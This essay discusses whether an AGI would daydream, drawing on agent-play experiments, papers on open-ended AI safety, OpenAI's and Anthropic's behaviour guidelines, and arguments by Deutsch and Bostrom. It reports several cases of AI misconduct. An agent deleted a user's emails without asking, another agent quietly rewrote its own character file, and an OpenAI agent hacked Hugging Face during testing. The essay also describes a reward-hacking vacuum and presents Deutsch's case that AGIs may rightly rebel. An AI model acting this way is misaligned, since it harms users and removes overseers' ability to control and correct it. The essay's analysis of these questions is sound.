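Whether an AGI would daydream matters to developers who are deciding how to use spare computing time, how tightly to control a system that invents things, and what they would owe a machine that thought for itself. A company that wants an AI system to prove a theorem or book a flight has little need to know.

If the reproduction claim were true, developers would get aimless thinking along with intelligence and would have to plan for it. If aimless thinking is optional, they have to decide whether it is worth the resources it uses.

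### A childhood for machines

The MIT team that put agents on an island proposes play as a phase of learning before work, like childhood for people. Developers usually specify a task and a measure of success. *Is this machine playing?* suggests that they could instead build a world, let an agent choose what to do in it, and give it jobs later. They could also train models to be more playful, since some models are much more playful than others.

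This need not be expensive. The team paid about $8,000 in total for more than a thousand hours of agent time, so thirty hours on the island cost very roughly $200. A developer could pay for a childhood once and copy the notes to other agents, whereas Branwen's daydreaming loop would add to the cost of using a model for as long as the loop ran.

The benefit depends on how closely the later work resembles the playground. More than half of the newcomers to the island failed to throw a block onto the Spire, compared with three of the thirteen experienced agents. But when the task was to build the tallest tower, the two groups did about equally well, and two of the experienced agents managed only four blocks, fewer than any newcomer.

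An agent that will handle refunds would need to play in something like a copy of the company's software with invented customers, because bowling with rocks would teach it nothing useful. That copy may be a dull place to play. When Kozachek and Srivastava left agents among office records, most of the agents only read them.

A developer who can list the skills a job needs may do better to give the agent exercises in them. Undirected exploration makes more sense when nobody knows what the agent will have to do or what its surroundings allow. Even the island's designers didn't know about the mid-jump throw.

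Agents can also learn things that aren't true. One concluded that the ring flew further than other objects because its shape was more aerodynamic, although the simulation has no aerodynamics. Even a true discovery can make an agent do worse. When the researchers deleted the mid-jump throw from Agent 1's notes, the agent got more objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them.

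These lessons were in text files, so a developer could read them before the agent started work. Checking them would be harder if play had changed the model's weights instead. The MIT team also suggests letting agents compare their lessons, because different agents tend to make different mistakes.

The team wants AI playgrounds to be contained. On the island, the agents had no access to the internet or to one another, and the program recorded everything they did. The team says AI should not improvise when it controls a car on a road or a robot in a factory.

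### Creativity and control

*Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) describes a tension between creativity and control. Engineers can reward a classifier for accuracy, but if they want a system to keep inventing things, they can only set up conditions that seem likely to produce inventions. A government does something similar when it sets rules for an economy without choosing its products.

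The result can differ from what the engineer wanted for two reasons. The incentives she builds in may not match her hopes, and the agents that emerge may acquire desires that don't match the incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate this by imagining evolution as a project to create beneficial intelligence. The only incentive was to survive and reproduce. People evolved hunger and sexual desire, which usually served that incentive, but later invented diets and birth control.

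Ecoffet and colleagues think nearly everything of moral worth in human life, including creativity and justice, came from people rising above the incentive evolution gave them. But most developers would be alarmed if a machine did the same with the incentive they gave it.

People have had mixed success steering open-ended processes in breeding and ecology. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations. Australians released cane toads to control a pest, but the toads did great damage to wildlife without affecting the pest. Ecoffet and colleagues make few firm recommendations, but they propose experiments. For example, researchers could run an open-ended search for a while, split it into several copies with different random numbers, and measure how far the copies diverge.

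Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, are more pessimistic. They use the definition from Hughes and colleagues, on which an open-ended system keeps producing things that are novel and learnable. Let Rₜ(A) be the harm that an observer at time t expects from an invention A, and let ε be the most harm anyone is willing to accept. A safety test fails to protect people if there are later times t′ and t* for which

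Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε, but Rₜ(A at t*) > ε

Suppose inspectors approve a chemistry machine because they expect its next hundred compounds to be harmless. The five-hundredth may be a poison unlike anything they considered, so they need to keep inspecting the machine after they approve it.

An inventive system won't necessarily do harm eventually. For example, a machine could meet the definition by inventing new card games forever. Because the system's output must also be learnable, inspectors who keep watching should have an advantage over those who stop, provided they can keep up.

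Sheth and colleagues also describe two incidents involving OpenClaw, a program for running LLM agents. In one, an agent was working through a user's inbox when the program ran short of memory and discarded an instruction to ask before acting, and the agent began deleting emails. In the other, an agent scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to the file describing its own character, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

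The inbox incident is a poor example of the dangers of creativity, because the agent was carrying on with its task. The second incident is closer to what worries Sheth and colleagues, since the agent was changing a file meant to guide it. The island agents had a similar file, but it came with an instruction not to edit it.

### What developers ask of models now

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI calls this value the foundation of its approach, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), and admits that its models don't yet fully live up to the Spec.

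The previous version of OpenAI's Model Spec had a section called "Be curious", which OpenAI removed when it cut guidance on style. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz regrets the removal because he doesn't think curiosity is a matter of style.

Being faithful to someone's intent is different from pursuing a goal by any means. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes a user who tells the model to get a $150 flight-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline waives the fee only for bereaved travellers, and the model must admit that it failed rather than invent a death in the family. In another example, the model agrees on a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit before it books a business trip, and must keep to both even if exceeding them would serve the user better.

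OpenAI doesn't want its models to choose large goals for themselves either. Its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), published before the rewrite, says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal and not one for models to pursue autonomously.

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It relies more on explaining the reasons for good behaviour, though it keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Anthropic wants Claude to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during this period of AI development. It says this is because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Anthropic also wants Claude to be able to play and be creative where appropriate.

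Neither company's approach rules out idle thought. Both focus mainly on what a model does and whether people can correct it. A model could make up a couplet about a cat between two bookings without breaking any important rule, but it would break one if it decided the user's trip was a waste of money and cancelled it.

It therefore seems possible for an assistant to explore freely in one setting and follow instructions in another, and there is a little evidence that models can do this. Claude Opus 4.7 played on the island when the opening message was "Begin", and worked on towers when the message asked for towers.

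The separation wasn't perfect, since one newcomer went to fetch the rock when it thought its towers were finished. That turned out well, but an agent with access to a company's bank account should stop when it has finished its task.

The agent also has to know which setting it is in. Mowshowitz reports that under the new Model Spec, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless someone explicitly says otherwise, even if they seem to be in a simulation. A developer who wants a model to play without worrying about side effects would have to tell it that its actions there have no real ones.

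That caution is sensible, because an AI can affect systems outside the test it is in. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* mentions an OpenAI agent that, while the company was testing it, hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

### Would it be wrong to make an AGI obey?

Deutsch thinks we should not ask an AGI to be obedient. In his view, building an AGI with a compulsion to play chess would be just as wrong as bringing up a child so that she could never decide for herself how to live. He thinks such an AGI would be entitled to rebel, and that sooner or later some would.

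His remedy is to give AGIs full human rights and the same membership of the culture as everyone else. He expects some to become criminals, as some people do, and suggests that courts could fine them. None of this applies to the AI of 2019, when he was writing. He says that giving Siri humiliating tasks might be weird but wouldn't harm Siri.

Deutsch also objects to letting AGIs evolve from a population of ape-like AIs in a virtual world. He concludes that if this worked, it would be the most immoral experiment in history, because nobody knows how to do it without causing vast suffering. Ecoffet and colleagues discuss evolution as an inspiration for this kind of search.

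One reply is that Deutsch assumes an AGI would be a person with human-like motives. He uses the word "people" for anything that can create explanations, and he seems to base the rights on that word. But confining a child to chess is wrong because she would want other things, be miserable, or miss out on a better life. A machine might be able to explain gravity without wanting anything for itself, and then it is hard to say whom the restriction would wrong.

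The reply is weakest for a copy of a human brain, which would object to confinement just as the original would. For other designs, much depends on whether an AI that can create explanations would also object. A mind can consider disobeying without wanting to, just as most people can imagine stealing a neighbour's bicycle and never do it. So even if a mind free to criticise every idea will eventually criticise its orders, as Deutsch might say, it may not want to disobey them.

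Contentment doesn't fully answer Deutsch, though. If someone bred human beings who loved taking orders, we would still think the breeder had done wrong. So if an AGI had interests of its own, its developers couldn't justify its obedience just by saying they had made it happy to obey.

A more practical argument is that people tolerate contrariness in children but not in machines. Parents may be annoyed when their daughter refuses to practise the piano and later be proud of her drumming, but the owner of a self-driving car that refuses to go to the airport will return it. Companies would therefore have little reason to build contrary machines, even if they could.

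This prediction is plausible, but it doesn't show that people would be right. If an AGI were a person, demanding obedience from it and not from a child might be mere prejudice. But the two differ in one relevant way. A child is small and adults have years to get to know her, while a company could run a million copies of a model on its release day, all contrary in the same way.

Deutsch's case for an AGI's right to disobey doesn't depend on whether its mind would wander, because a machine could daydream between tasks and still obey every instruction.

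### Would playful machines lose?

Developers might want to build playful machines and still see those machines disappear. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that in a future where minds run on computers, evolution could eliminate the activities that make life worth living.

1. Minds of this kind can copy and alter themselves, so their population can evolve quickly.
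2. They compete for limited resources, such as energy and computing power.
3. Play, art and humour use some of those resources.
4. These activities helped our ancestors, for instance by attracting mates and allies, but they may not help such minds.
5. If they don't, minds without them will multiply faster and eventually own nearly everything.

A small but lasting difference in growth is enough to produce this outcome, even if nobody wants it. Suppose two groups begin with equal resources. The workers never play, and their resources grow by 10 percent a year. The players spend a tenth of their potential growth on play, so their resources grow by 9 percent. The last column of the table shows the case where play also leads to discoveries that add two percentage points, so the players' resources grow by 11 percent.

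| Years | Players' share if play only costs | Players' share if play returns twice its cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 29% | 71% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% |

The argument therefore holds only if play uses more resources than its benefits justify. The evidence doesn't settle whether that is true even for people, and the island agents learned useful things using few resources.

But players would also have to beat rivals that explored without playing. If a third group made the same discoveries through a planned search that used half the resources, it would grow by 11.5 percent a year and overtake the players too. Branwen's robots, which each commit to a guess about where to find water, would be such rivals. Play would survive only if it took fewer resources than any other way of making some discoveries, or if it used so few that competition never removed it.

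Play might also survive as a signal. Dancing, for example, is a hard-to-fake sign of health, and Bostrom discusses displays of this kind. Machines that could inspect one another's code would have less need for such displays. Some machines could earn a living by being funny as long as people had money to spend, but the money might be their only reason for joking.

Ecoffet and colleagues similarly argue that if people organised society only to maximise reproduction, they would lose creativity, love and justice as inefficient. People have mostly not done so, and they also limit competition, for example with laws on working hours. Bostrom thinks controlling evolution in the long run would require a "singleton", a single authority at the highest level that can prevent challenges to its rule. Such an authority could protect play, but it would be dangerous if its aims were bad.

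### Harm with and without a goal

Neither the reproduction claim nor the pure-purpose claim shows that an AGI would be safe. A machine that serves only its goals is harmless if its goal is to win at chess and it can only move the pieces. Even a household machine can go wrong if its reward is badly chosen. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt, so it punctures its own bag and collects the same dirt forever. They also discuss a far more powerful machine that turns the planet into paperclips.

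A machine can do harm even when it explores without a goal. A robot in a chemical plant might release poisonous gas by opening a valve just to see what happens. The same habit would be harmless on an island with twelve cubes.

Someone deciding whether to release an AGI would therefore need to know not only whether it daydreamed, but also what it could affect, any goals it had, and whether anyone could stop it. The user whose agent deleted the emails knew what task it was doing, but couldn't stop it remotely.
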